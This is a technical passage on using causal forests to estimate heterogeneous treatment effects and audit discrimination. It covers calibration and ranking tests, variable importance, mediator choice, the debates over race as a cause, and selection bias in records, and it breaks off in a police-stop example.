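The calibration test checks a forest's estimates against outcomes, using a regression with two coefficients:

Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ) = α τ̄ (Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) + β (τ̂(Xᵢ) − τ̄)(Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) + error

Here τ̄ is the average of the forest's estimates. According to grf's *Omnibus evaluation of the quality of the random forest estimates via calibration*, an α of 1 suggests that this average is correct, and a β of 1 suggests that the forest's estimates of the variation are also well calibrated.

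Suppose a forest predicts that a program raises one group's pay by $5 an hour and another's by $3. If β is 1, such differences are about right on average. If β is 0.5, the true difference is typically about $1, so the forest exaggerates the variation. A β above 1 means the forest understates the variation, and a β near 0 means its estimates have no linear relationship to the true effects. If β is significantly greater than zero, the analyst can reject the hypothesis that the effect is the same for everyone.

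An α near 0 means the data do not support the forest's average estimate. However, α is roughly the true average effect divided by τ̄, so it becomes unstable when both are close to zero. A program that helps half the workers and harms the other half by the same amount could produce almost any α, even if the forest describes the variation well.

A β near 0 doesn't prove that the effect is constant. The forest may have had too little data to find the variation, or may lack the covariate that predicts it.

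### Ranking people on held-out data

A more direct check tests whether the people with the highest predicted effects really do have larger effects. The analyst grows a forest on part of the data and uses it to rank the people in the rest, the test sample, by predicted effect. The analyst then divides the test sample into groups by rank and averages the doubly robust scores in each group. As with honest splitting, the scores must come from models separate from the forest that produced the ranking.

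The targeting operator characteristic, or TOC, summarizes the result without requiring a choice of groups. For each fraction q, it is the average effect among the top-ranked fraction q of people, minus the average effect for everyone. Here is a made-up test sample in five equal groups:

| Group, by predicted effect | Average score | Top fraction q | Average effect in the top fraction | TOC(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
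| Highest | 8 | 0.2 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| Second | 6 | 0.4 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| Third | 5 | 0.6 | 6.33 | 1.33 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0.8 | 5.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest | 2 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The area under the TOC curve is one rank-weighted average treatment effect. Averaging the five values above gives about 1.4, though grf uses a finer grid. If the ranking were useless, the average effect in every group would be about 5 and the area would be close to zero. Dividing the estimated area by its standard error therefore gives a test for variation. The top-ranked people count in every value of the curve, so the test is sensitive to large effects in a small group.

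Sverdrup and colleagues demonstrate the test on an experiment that randomly assigned about 2,500 Americans on low incomes to take a cognitive test before or after payday. They grew a forest on 60% of the data and tested its ranking on the rest. The area was 0.0061 with a standard error of 0.0092, which gave no clear evidence that the effect of being paid varied. The result doesn't rule out variation, since the test sample had only about 1,000 people. They also kept only the ten covariates that best predicted scores on the cognitive test, which may not be the ones that predict the effect.

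In the Brazilian data, they ranked all the students using out-of-bag predictions instead of setting aside a test sample. They warn that this reuse of the data removes the test's exact guarantees. The forest's estimates differed between students, but the one-sided p-value was 0.65, so the ranking did slightly worse than a random order would on average. (Their text describes this as rejecting the hypothesis of no variation, which is a mistake.)

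A ranking can also come from a single covariate instead of a forest. Ranking students by financial autonomy, a survey measure, from lowest to highest gave an area of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.22. The effect on the lowest fifth was about 1.1 points above average. The researchers chose this covariate after seeing other results from the same students, which weakens the evidence. But the two-sided p-value is about 0.001, and multiplying it by 13, the number of covariates they could have chosen, still gives only about 0.02. The forest's ranking may have failed because it combined one useful covariate with a dozen noisy ones.

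### The best linear projection

A best linear projection is an ordinary regression of the doubly robust scores on a few covariates. Its coefficients show how the effect changes, on average, with each covariate when the others stay the same. In the Brazilian data, the coefficient on the autonomy index was −0.033 with a standard error of 0.013, so a student 30 points higher on the index gained about one point less from the program. The coefficients for sex, unemployment and receiving cash transfers were not significant at the 5% level.

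The projection is easy to read, and its standard errors are more reliable than those of the forest's individual estimates. However, Rehill and Biddle (2023) point out in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning* that it can detect only straight-line patterns. If a program helps workers under 30 and over 60 but nobody in between, the coefficient on age could be close to zero.

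Rehill and Biddle used causal forests to study the returns to education among 15,360 Australians. An extra year of education raised annual income by an estimated $5,753 on average. In the projection, the return was about $2,950 lower for women than for men, with a standard error of about $710. They stress that the study was a demonstration and probably left out important confounders.

### Confounded differences can pass every check

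None of these checks can show that a forest has estimated a causal effect. Suppose a training program has no effect on anyone's pay. In the north, managers send their most able workers to the program, and these workers already earn $5 an hour more than their colleagues. In the south, managers choose trainees by lottery. The records include region but not ability.

A causal forest will estimate an effect of about $5 in the north and zero in the south. It will pass the calibration test with both coefficients near 1, because northern trainees in the held-out data also earn $5 more. The ranked groups will differ, the area under the TOC curve will be positive, and the linear projection will have a large coefficient on region. The difference between regions is real, but it comes from how trainees were selected. The doubly robust scores don't correct for this, since they use the same incomplete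 covariates.

Another diagnostic in grf's documentation compares the covariates of treated and untreated people after weighting them by 1/ê and 1/(1 − ê) respectively, where ê is the estimated propensity score. A large imbalance would show that the propensity scores are poorly estimated. But even if the groups matched on every recorded covariate, they could still differ in something unrecorded, such as ability.

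### Variable importance

Once there is evidence that an effect varies, analysts usually ask which covariates predict the variation. The standard measure in grf counts how often the trees split on each covariate, giving more weight to splits near the top. Rehill and Biddle call this measure relatively naive and suggest using it only as a starting point.

Bénard and Josse propose a measure with a clearer meaning. The importance of covariate j is the share of the variation in effects that is lost without it:

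I(j) = (Var[τ(X)] − Var[E(τ(X) | X⁽⁻ʲ⁾)]) / Var[τ(X)]

where X⁽⁻ʲ⁾ is all the covariates except j. To estimate it, they center outcome and treatment using every covariate, then grow one forest with covariate j and another without it, and measure how much the predictions change. The second forest includes their correction for dropping a confounder. They also subtract the change that occurs when a forest is regrown with nothing dropped, since that comes only from the random choices in growing trees.

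Bénard and Josse compared the two measures on 3,000 simulated observations with eight covariates. The treatment effect depended only on the first two. The third and fourth influenced the outcome but not the effect. The fifth was correlated with the first at 0.9 but influenced nothing. The table shows averages over 50 repetitions.

| Covariate | True importance | Bénard and Josse's estimate | Split count |
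|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (changes the effect) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 2 (changes the effect) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 3 (changes only the outcome) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 4 (changes only the outcome) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 5 (correlated with covariate 1) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

Covariate 5 looks slightly more important than covariate 2 by split counts, although covariate 2 has the highest true importance. The trees often split on covariate 5 because it is a good substitute for covariate 1 when covariate 1 is not in the random selection available at a split. They also split on covariates 3 and 4 because centering did not fully remove the complicated effects of these covariates on the outcome.

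Bénard and Josse's measure has the opposite weakness, because two covariates that carry the same information can both appear unimportant. In their example, a survey experiment asked 13,198 Americans about government spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and the wording strongly affected how many thought the government spent too much. Political views had an importance of 0.18 and party affiliation 0.09, but removing both lost 0.51 of the variation in the effect. In a study of weight gain after quitting smoking, sex had little importance by itself, but the group made up of sex, height, initial weight and birth control was the most important. An auditor should therefore measure the importance of race together with close correlates such as neighborhood before concluding that an effect doesn't vary with race. No formal test yet exists for whether an importance is greater than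 zero.

A covariate that predicts variation in the treatment effect does not necessarily cause it. Rehill and Biddle note that this is true even in experiments, because randomizing the treatment doesn't randomize the covariates. They give the example of a service that helps a linguistic minority less because it isn't available in their language. Language would then predict the effect, but the lack of translation would cause the difference, and the provider could fix that.

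### The Rhode Island experiment

*Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) provides a larger randomized example. It evaluates a job-search program using data on people who claimed unemployment benefits between February 2022 and September 2023. Each week, the state randomly selected about 150 new claimants, later 135, and sent them a letter requiring them to meet a job coach or risk losing benefits. The study compares 11,700 selected claimants with 11,849 others. About 31% of those selected never attended the meeting, so the results measure the effect of being selected, not of the coaching.

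Selection raised annualized wages by an estimated $1,153, with a 95% interval from $166 to $2,141. It raised the share of claimants who found work by 1.5 percentage points and reduced the time on benefits by 1.99 weeks. A simple comparison of selected and unselected claimants shows a wage difference of only $29. The number selected was roughly fixed but the number of claimants was not, so the chance of selection varied from week to week. Claimants in weeks with a higher chance tended to earn less afterwards. Li and colleagues therefore compared people within each week and then averaged over weeks.

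Their estimates also depend on the population being averaged over. The $1,153 estimate weights each week by its number of claimants, so it is an average over all claimants. A regression with a separate intercept for each week gives $1,100, because it effectively uses overlap weights. To calculate what the program saved the state, they weighted weeks by the number of people selected, since only those people's benefits changed. The saving was $676 per selected claimant, or $2.64 for every dollar the program cost.

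To look for variation, they grew a separate causal forest for each week, using age, sex, race, education, number of dependents and previous wage. They then averaged the forests' predictions, giving more weight to weeks with more claimants. The estimated wage effect was positive for every claimant and largest for older workers, even as a share of their previous wage. The estimated effect on finding work was smaller for claimants with higher earnings and more education, but they still spent nearly two fewer weeks on benefits.

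Li and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and report no calibration test, ranking test or intervals for the forest's estimates. Positive estimates for everyone do not show that everyone gained, because averaging over dozens of forests pulls the estimates toward the overall mean and could hide groups whose wages the program lowered. Each forest also learned from only about 280 claimants. One way to test the pattern would be to grow forests on half of the weeks, rank the claimants in the other half, and average their doubly robust scores by rank.

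Even that test might not settle the question for wages. The standard error of the average wage effect is about $500. If wages vary equally in both groups, the difference in effect between the older and younger halves of the sample has a standard error of about $1,000. That difference would have to be around $2,000, nearly twice the average effect, to be statistically significant. The data are more informative about time on benefits, where a difference of about half a week would be significant.

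## What the effect of a protected attribute means

A causal forest can estimate the effect of sex on pay in the same way as it estimates the effect of a training program. For the program, the two potential outcomes are easy to imagine, because the same worker could have joined or stayed out. It is harder to say what a woman's pay would have been if she had been a man and nothing else about her had changed. Researchers disagree about whether such questions have answers, and this affects the choice of covariates for the forest.

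### Whether race or sex can be a treatment

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. His slogan was "no causation without manipulation." Under this rule, a researcher has to say what change they have in mind. Suppose someone asks what a Black job applicant would earn if he were white. The change could be a different skin color on the day of the interview, a different name from birth, or white parents with another income and address. Each of these would probably lead to different earnings, so unless the researcher specifies the change, one of the applicant's two potential outcomes, his earnings if he were white, has no definite value.

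Other researchers, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist James Heckman, reply that something can be a cause even if nobody is able to change it. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, point out that we can estimate what smoking does to health even though experimenters are not allowed to make people smoke. This answers the practical objection, but the ambiguity remains because "being white", unlike "smoking twenty cigarettes a day", does not describe a fairly definite change.

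Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid the ambiguity by studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. The treatment is then an employer's belief about an applicant's race. The same employer could have read the same application with a different name on it, so either potential outcome could have occurred. The treatment begins when the employer first forms the belief, so an analyst can treat the applicant's earlier schooling as an ordinary covariate.

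Greiner adds in *Timing Is Everything*, a 2007 blog post, that this works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened before that moment. American law usually does so in hiring, where it doesn't hold an employer responsible for the poor schools an applicant attended. It may not excuse a university that gives women's sports less money because its female students show less interest. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest, so we may not want to take it as given.

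The approach covers only outcomes that somebody decides. Researchers studying how race affects health over a lifetime have no single decision-maker whose perception they could vary. Mossé and colleagues also object that beliefs about a person's race come together with beliefs about their education and background. Perceived race may therefore be as hard to separate from other characteristics as race itself.

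### Components of race

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into components, such as a person's name or neighborhood, and study the ones that can change. In one kind of study they describe, researchers show people a racial cue and record how they respond. In the other, researchers compare members of the same group who differ in one component. For example, if a housing lottery moved some Black families to a new neighborhood, comparing them with the Black families who stayed would show the effect of the neighborhood. The results are useful for policy because governments can change where people are able to live but not their ancestry.

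But the effect of one component is not the effect of race as a whole. An employer might respond strongly to names and ignore addresses. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann also argues that changing one component can alter what the others mean. If researchers sent employers in a city a huge number of résumés from applicants called Jamal, the employers might come to think the name is more common. Mossé and colleagues reply that an ordinary experiment is too small to have this effect, though a large policy change might have it.

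### The argument that social categories can't be switched alone

Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu make a more basic objection. They argue that social facts about neighborhood, income and arrest rates are part of what a race is, not just correlates of a physical trait. They conclude that it makes no sense to change a person's race while holding all of those facts fixed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply this to perceptions. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black arrestee and a white arrestee, both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black arrestee and surprising for the white one. A record with no earlier arrests may also impress the prosecutor more if the arrestee is Black, because Black Americans face a higher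 risk of arrest, which makes a clean record more unusual. Matching the files on location or arrest record therefore makes the arrestees differ in how unusual that fact is for someone of their race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black.

They conclude that an analyst who chooses what to hold equal is making a moral judgment about which people deserve the same treatment, and should defend it openly, not that testing for discrimination is impossible. Suppose that, among arrestees with the same number of earlier arrests, prosecutors charge white people more often than Black people. This is discrimination against white people only if prosecutors should ignore that police arrest Black people more readily.

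This is a strong argument against treating the choice of covariates as purely technical, but a weaker one against the estimates themselves. If a prosecutor would charge the person in a file under one name but not under another, the name affects the decision, whatever we call that effect.

### Causal abstraction

Mossé and colleagues accept that social facts may be part of race but argue that race can still be a cause. They give the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, "because it is crimson" and "because it is red" are both true explanations, at different levels of detail.

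One objection to treating race as a cause is based on the rule that a researcher must be able to change each variable in a causal model without directly changing the others. "Red" and "crimson" break this rule if they appear in the same model, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson. If names are part of what race is, race and names break it too. The solution is to use a detailed model that contains variables such as names, ancestry and schooling, and a separate, simpler model that contains race. A mapping between the models defines which combinations of details count as which race. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if changing the details and then translating the result into the simpler model gives the same answer as translating first and then changing race.

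This condition holds for the bird because every shade of red has the same effect, but it may fail for race. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé could affect callbacks more or less than changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. The effect of race would then be an average over many possible changes, and somebody would have to choose the weights. Mossé and colleagues say that this choice is partly moral and that their method only makes it explicit. Their account allows race to be a cause, but an auditor still has to decide which characteristics to hold fixed.

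### Several effects of race from one experiment

Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that both sides of this debate wrongly assume that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. An experimenter can show a decision-maker two people who differ in race and also in characteristics that usually go with race. The difference in response is still a causal effect, because the same decision-maker could have met either person. Letting those characteristics vary as they do in each group gives a different effect of race from holding everything else equal.

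Leavitt demonstrates this with an earlier experiment in which Hispanic Americans heard a campaign speech and rated the candidate from 0 to 1. The researchers randomly described the candidate as white or Latino, and randomly chose whether the speech was in English, included Spanish with an American accent, or included Spanish with a native accent. The table shows the ratings for the two Spanish versions and how often real candidates who advertised in Spanish had a native accent.

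| Candidate | Rating with American accent | Rating with native accent | Real candidates with native accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 83% |

When the candidates have the same accent, ethnicity has almost no estimated effect on the rating (−0.01, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.03). If each candidate instead has the accents typical of their group, the average rating is about 0.60 for the Hispanic candidate and 0.50 for the Anglo one, an effect of 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15).

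Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do reward Hispanic candidates, but for being Hispanic in the way such candidates usually are. A skeptic could answer that voters reward a native accent and would reward it just as much in an Anglo candidate. The results are consistent with both interpretations. The near-zero estimate also depends on excluding the speeches given entirely in English, for which respondents did prefer the Hispanic candidate.

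### What a correspondence experiment randomizes

Experiments with fictitious résumés, like Bertrand and Mullainathan's, are called correspondence experiments. The applicants don't exist, so the experiment varies names rather than anyone's race, and a difference in callbacks is an effect of the name. To call it an effect of perceived race, researchers must also assume that employers inferred nothing else from the name that affected their decisions.

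Some employers may not notice the name or may not read it as the researchers intended. Leavitt shows how to adjust for this. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers callbacks by 3 percentage points and changes the perceived race for 75% of employers. If the name has no influence on the other 25%, and no employer reads the names the opposite way, the effect among employers whose perception changed is 3/0.75, or 4 points. The earlier example of training offers and hours of training used the same division. Many experiments don't measure employers' perceptions, so they can report only the overall 3-point effect.

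The order in which people see information also matters. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* points out that email recipients see the sender's name before deciding whether to open the message, but see other details, such as the sender's political party, only if they open it. Putting the same party in every email therefore holds party constant only for recipients who open the message.

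Experimenters also have to decide what to keep the same. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study that sent testers to bargain for cars. The testers wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script, but kept their own accents. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. The design in effect treated accent as part of race and clothing as separate from it. The textbook suggests that controlling for many such characteristics gives a lower bound on discrimination, because it leaves out any discrimination that works through them.

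Observational records cover real people and decisions that experiments can rarely reach, such as pay rises and promotions for staff with ten years' service. But nobody has randomized anything in these records, and an employee's name, schooling and career vary together. The race recorded in a personnel file may also differ from the race a manager perceives.

### How the covariates determine the effect

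Suppose a firm employs equal numbers of men and women. Half of the men and a fifth of the women hold senior posts. Men earn 100 in senior posts and 60 in junior ones, and women earn 4 less in each. Assume for now that the men and women are alike in every other way that affects pay.

| | Share in senior posts | Senior pay | Junior pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 100 | 60 | 80 |
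| Women | 20% | 96 | 56 | 64 |

The total gap is 16. If the auditor leaves grade out of X, local centering subtracts the same predicted pay, 72, from everyone. Women then average 8 below this prediction and men 8 above it, so the forest estimates an effect of −16 for being a woman.

If the auditor adds grade to X, the predicted pay is about 98.9 for senior staff and 57.5 for junior staff. Subtracting these predictions from actual pay removes the pay difference between grades. A senior woman is now only 2.9 below the prediction and a senior man 1.1 above it. The forest estimates an effect of −4 in both grades. This estimate compares women and men in the same grade, while the estimate without grade also includes the pay difference that arises because fewer women hold senior posts. Both are accurate.

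Grade is a mediator, meaning a variable that the treatment affects and that in turn affects the outcome. Let M(1) be the grade that a person would have as a woman and M(0) the grade that the same person would have as a man, and let Y(w, m) be the pay that goes with sex w and grade m. Then:

- The total effect is E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))], or 64 − 80 = −16.
- The direct effect is E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]. It gives women the grades that men have but pays them as women, so it equals 76 − 80 = −4.
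- The indirect effect is E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]. It gives men the grades that women have and pays them as men, so it equals 68 − 80 = −12.

Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. They need not do so when the pay gap differs between grades.

"Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through the mediators the auditor chose. If women at the firm negotiate less over pay and negotiation isn't in X, the resulting pay difference counts as part of the direct effect. Adding a measure of negotiation would shrink the direct effect without any change in how the firm treats women.

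A mediator is easily mistaken for a confounder. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) recounts a well-known case in which the University of California, Berkeley, seemed to favor men in graduate admissions. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Binkyte and colleagues call this confounding, but the department is better described as a mediator, because a person's sex comes before their choice of department. Comparing men and women within departments is the right way to test whether admissions staff favored men. It doesn't measure the total effect of sex on admission, which includes whatever leads women to apply to different departments.

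Some covariates are decisions by the organization under audit. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) criticizes fairness studies of lending for treating the size, length and interest rate of a loan as characteristics of the borrower, although the bank chooses them. If the bank charges women higher rates and some of them default as a result, an analysis that holds the rate fixed will miss the bank's part in those defaults. The auditor of the pay data faces the same problem, because the firm decides who gets a senior post.

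Total effects are harder to define for race than for sex. Boys and girls are born into similar families, so a simple comparison of men and women comes fairly close to a total effect, at least before differences arise in who applies to the firm. Black and white children are born into families with different average wealth. Parental wealth belongs in X if it is a confounder, but if it is one of the ways race affects people's lives, holding it fixed removes part of the effect. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, note that even birth is not a natural starting point, because the parents' race already affected the family before then.

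### When promoted women are abler than promoted men

The within-grade gap of 4 was the true direct effect only because the men and women in each grade were otherwise alike. They are unlikely to be alike if the firm holds women to a higher standard for promotion. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have high ability, which adds 10 to anyone's pay and doesn't appear in the records. The firm still pays every woman 4 less than a man of the same grade and ability. It also still promotes half of the men and a fifth of the women, but now the only women it promotes are those with high ability.

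| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High-ability staff who win promotion | 60% | 40% |
| Other staff who win promotion | 40% | 0% |
| High-ability share of senior staff | 60% | 100% |
| High-ability share of junior staff | 40% | 37.5% |
| Average senior pay | 100 | 100 |
| Average junior pay | 60 | 55.75 |

Senior women now earn the same as senior men, because their greater ability adds 4 to their pay on average, which offsets the 4 that the firm takes away. A causal forest with grade in X would estimate a gap of zero in senior posts and 4.25 in junior ones. The firm underpays every woman by the same amount, but the auditor might report that it underpays only junior women. If ability were worth 20 instead of 10, senior women would earn 4 more than senior men.

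Men and women at this firm are equally able overall but not within a grade, because ability and sex both affect promotion. Unconfoundedness therefore holds only if X excludes grade. More data, honest splitting or a better confidence interval would not remove the bias from including it. A forest that leaves grade out would correctly estimate the total gap, which is now 15.4.

Recording ability would fix most of the problem. Among high-ability staff in senior posts, men earn 104 and women 100, so the gap of 4 reappears. The gap is also 4 at both levels of ability in junior posts. But the firm has no senior women without high ability, so overlap fails among senior staff without high ability, and the data cannot show what the firm would have paid such women.

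### Discrimination at a single decision

An auditor can still study one decision using data shaped by earlier discrimination, under certain conditions. Gaebler and colleagues set out these conditions using the example of prosecutors who decide whether to charge people the police have arrested. The police may have discriminated in making the arrests, and the data exclude anyone they let go.

There are two perceptions of race in this example. A police officer perceives a person's race before deciding whether to make an arrest, and a prosecutor later perceives it when reading the file. The arrest and the file come after the officer's perception but before the prosecutor's. For a study of the prosecutor, they are therefore covariates that predate the treatment. The quantity of interest is

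E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1]

M = 1 means that the police arrested the person. Y(b, 1) is the charging decision that the prosecutor would make if the arrestee seemed to be Black, and Y(w, 1) is the decision if the same arrestee seemed to be white. Data on arrested people are enough to estimate this if three conditions hold:

- **Timing.** The covariates must be fixed before the prosecutor perceives the arrestee's race.
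- **Subset ignorability.** Among arrested people with the same covariates, perceived race must be unrelated to the potential charging decisions, or Y(z, 1) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, where Z is the race that the prosecutor perceives. This fails if prosecutors use information that the analyst lacks and that information differs between the groups.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of case must have some chance of involving either a Black or a white arrestee. This fails if the police arrested only Black people for some offense.

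Subset ignorability is the unconfoundedness assumption applied only to people who reached the decision stage, so a causal forest can estimate the effect under the same conditions. For a prosecutor's decision, the analyst needs all the relevant information the prosecutor had, but doesn't need to know why the police arrested each person.

Gaebler and colleagues tested this in simulations where both police and prosecutors discriminate. The prosecutors' bias raised the chance of a charge by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the setting. When the analysis included the officer's report, the estimates were right on average and the 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time. Without the report, the estimates were too low in every setting, and the intervals contained the true effect 1% to 30% of the time.

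The cause is the same as for the promoted women. The simulated police arrest Black people on weaker grounds, so the Black arrestees are less likely to have committed a crime, and prosecutors see this in the reports. When the analysis omits the reports, the weaker cases hide some of the prosecutors' bias. But the error was small. In the middle setting, where the true effect is 30 points, the simulation's parameters imply an estimate of about 28. Coverage was poor mainly because each simulated dataset was so large that the intervals were narrow.

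Gaebler and colleagues then analyzed real charging decisions for felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black arrestees and 50% of white ones. After using a linear regression to adjust for criminal history, the alleged offense and other case details, they estimated that the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees than for similar white arrestees (95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 higher). They estimated that the rate for men was 2.5 points higher than for similar women (1.4 to 3.7).

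Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute that the first result shows little racial discrimination by prosecutors. Gaebler and colleagues separate the prosecutors' bias from the accumulated effects of earlier discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the two can't be separated, because earlier discrimination helped create the associations that prosecutors now have with race. They add that charging people with the same arrest record at equal rates is fair only if that record should count the same for both groups. The estimate is still informative about how prosecutors responded to similar files, if the records include what the prosecutors relied on. It doesn't measure whether the police should have made the arrests.

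In the pay example, an auditor can apply this method to the people who set salaries, treating grade as already set. The records would have to include ability, or whatever evidence of it the salary-setters saw. The method also works best when different people decide promotions and pay. If the same manager does both, it is hard to imagine changing the manager's perception of an employee's sex after the promotion but before the pay decision. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which is especially serious for police use of force.

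Whether an effect is total or belongs to one decision also depends on where the analysis starts. For people the police have stopped, the combined effect of race on arrest and charging is a total effect. If the analysis starts with everyone an officer sees, the same quantity is an effect at a later stage, among those the officer chose to stop. An audit should therefore state whose decisions it covers and which earlier events it takes as given.

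### Total and direct effects in law

American civil rights laws typically forbid action taken "because of" a protected trait. Greiner (2007) observes in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* that this wording seems to call for a causal inquiry. Courts often use a but-for test to decide whether the outcome would have been different without the trait. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about an employer who fired a gay man, the US Supreme Court described this test as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes.

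As Mossé and colleagues explain, the judges disagreed about what to hold fixed when changing the man's sex. The majority held fixed the sex of the people he was attracted to, so they compared him with a woman attracted to men. The employer would not have fired her, so the majority found that he lost his job because of his sex. The dissenters held fixed that he was gay, so they compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. An auditor makes a similar choice when deciding whether to include grade in X.

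The but-for test is therefore compatible with both the direct and the total effect. In the first version of the pay example, a senior woman would earn 4 more but for her sex if her grade stayed the same (the direct effect), and the firm's women would earn 16 more on average if their chances of promotion changed too (the total effect). Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, also covers cases where sex was one motive among several, so the but-for test is not the only standard.

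Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, usually with discriminatory intent. The closest statistical counterpart is a direct effect at one decision, a connection Majumdar and colleagues make for loan terms. The gap of 4 within grades would be evidence of disparate treatment but not proof, because it could come from negotiation or some other factor missing from the records. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to equating disparate treatment with the effect of perceived race. They argue that researchers who do so usually remove the parts of that effect they consider fair, and rarely explain how they chose those parts.

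Disparate impact occurs when a rule or practice applies to everyone but disadvantages one group, and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job. The indirect effect, which is 12 in the pay example, doesn't always measure disparate impact. If managers promote men over equally able women, the 12 comes from disparate treatment in promotion. If the firm promotes only people who can work late, and fewer women can, the same 12 could be a disparate impact. An auditor can't distinguish these cases from the pay data alone, and would need to examine promotion as a separate outcome and identify the rule that causes the difference.

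In an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not amend Title VII, which has expressly covered disparate impact in employment since 1991.

Binkyte and colleagues, who write mainly about European law, propose a second but-for test for organizations that use algorithms. The test is whether the outcome would have been different without the algorithm. They compare the total effect of the protected attribute on the algorithm's decisions with its total effect on earlier human decisions. Suppose being a woman lowered the chance of a loan by 10 percentage points when bank staff decided, and lowers it by 6 points now that an algorithm decides. The algorithm has reduced the disparity by 4 points, but women are still 6 points less likely to get a loan.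 Whether the remaining disparity is unlawful depends on how it arises and whether the bank can justify it.

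## How audit data can bias the estimate

The estimate depends on the auditor's choice of effect and covariates, but also on records that someone else kept for another purpose. These records may lack comparable people, leave out everyone an organization turned away, or misstate a person's outcome or group. A causal forest still returns an estimate and an interval when the records have these problems.

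### When covariates almost determine the group

A person's neighborhood can come close to determining their race in the data. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and approves Black applicants less often than similar white applicants, by an amount that differs between neighborhoods:

| Neighborhood | Applicants | Black applicants | Propensity score | Gap in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 10 points |
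| Mixed | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.50 | 4 points |
| Mostly Black | 2,000 | 1,960 | 0.98 | 2 points |

The average gap over all applicants is 6.6 points, but an estimate of it depends heavily on the 100 Black applicants in mostly white neighborhoods. Only one in 50 applicants there is Black, so the doubly robust score gives each Black applicant a weight of 1/0.02, or 50. If the lender had approved one more of these 100 people, the estimated gap would be 50/10,000, or half a percentage point, smaller. One more approval of a Black applicant in a mixed neighborhood would reduce it by only 0.02 points.

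The forest's estimates for single profiles have the same weakness as the earlier estimate that combined two job grades. If half of the neighbors of x come from mostly white neighborhoods and half from mixed ones, those from mixed neighborhoods dominate the weighted regression. The estimate is then about 4.4 points, even if x is in a mostly white neighborhood where the gap is 10. If the gap were larger in mixed neighborhoods, the estimate for x would be too high instead.

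Plotting the estimated propensity scores for each group usually reveals poor overlap. But a regression forest averages over similar applicants, so it can give a score of 0.03 for a neighborhood with no Black applicants. For this reason, it also helps to count the members of each group in every important category.

A common remedy is trimming, which drops everyone whose propensity score falls outside a chosen range. With a range of 0.05 to 0.95, only the mixed neighborhoods remain and the gap is 4 points. This estimate is much more stable, but it leaves out 7,000 applicants, including 58% of the Black applicants. Overlap weighting keeps everyone but gives most of the weight to the mixed neighborhoods, so its estimate is 4.6 points. As Gaebler and colleagues warn, the effect in a restricted population can differ substantially from the effect in the original one.

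Dropping neighborhood from X would restore overlap, but the estimate would then include any differences in approval that come from location.

### When records leave people out

Police records cover only the people officers stopped, and personnel files cover only the people a firm hired. If race or sex influenced those decisions, the groups in the records may not be comparable, even if they were comparable before that selection.

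Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, started a debate about this problem in studies of police violence. They count every sighting of a civilian by an officer as an encounter, whether or not the officer makes a stop. Here is a made-up example in which officers stop everyone who commits an assault but stop jaywalkers only if they belong to a minority:

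| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Assaults, all leading to a stop | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force after an assault | 30 | 40 |
| Jaywalkers stopped, out of 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force after jaywalking | 0 | 10 |
| Force per recorded stop | 30% | 25% |
| Force per encounter | 3% | 5% |

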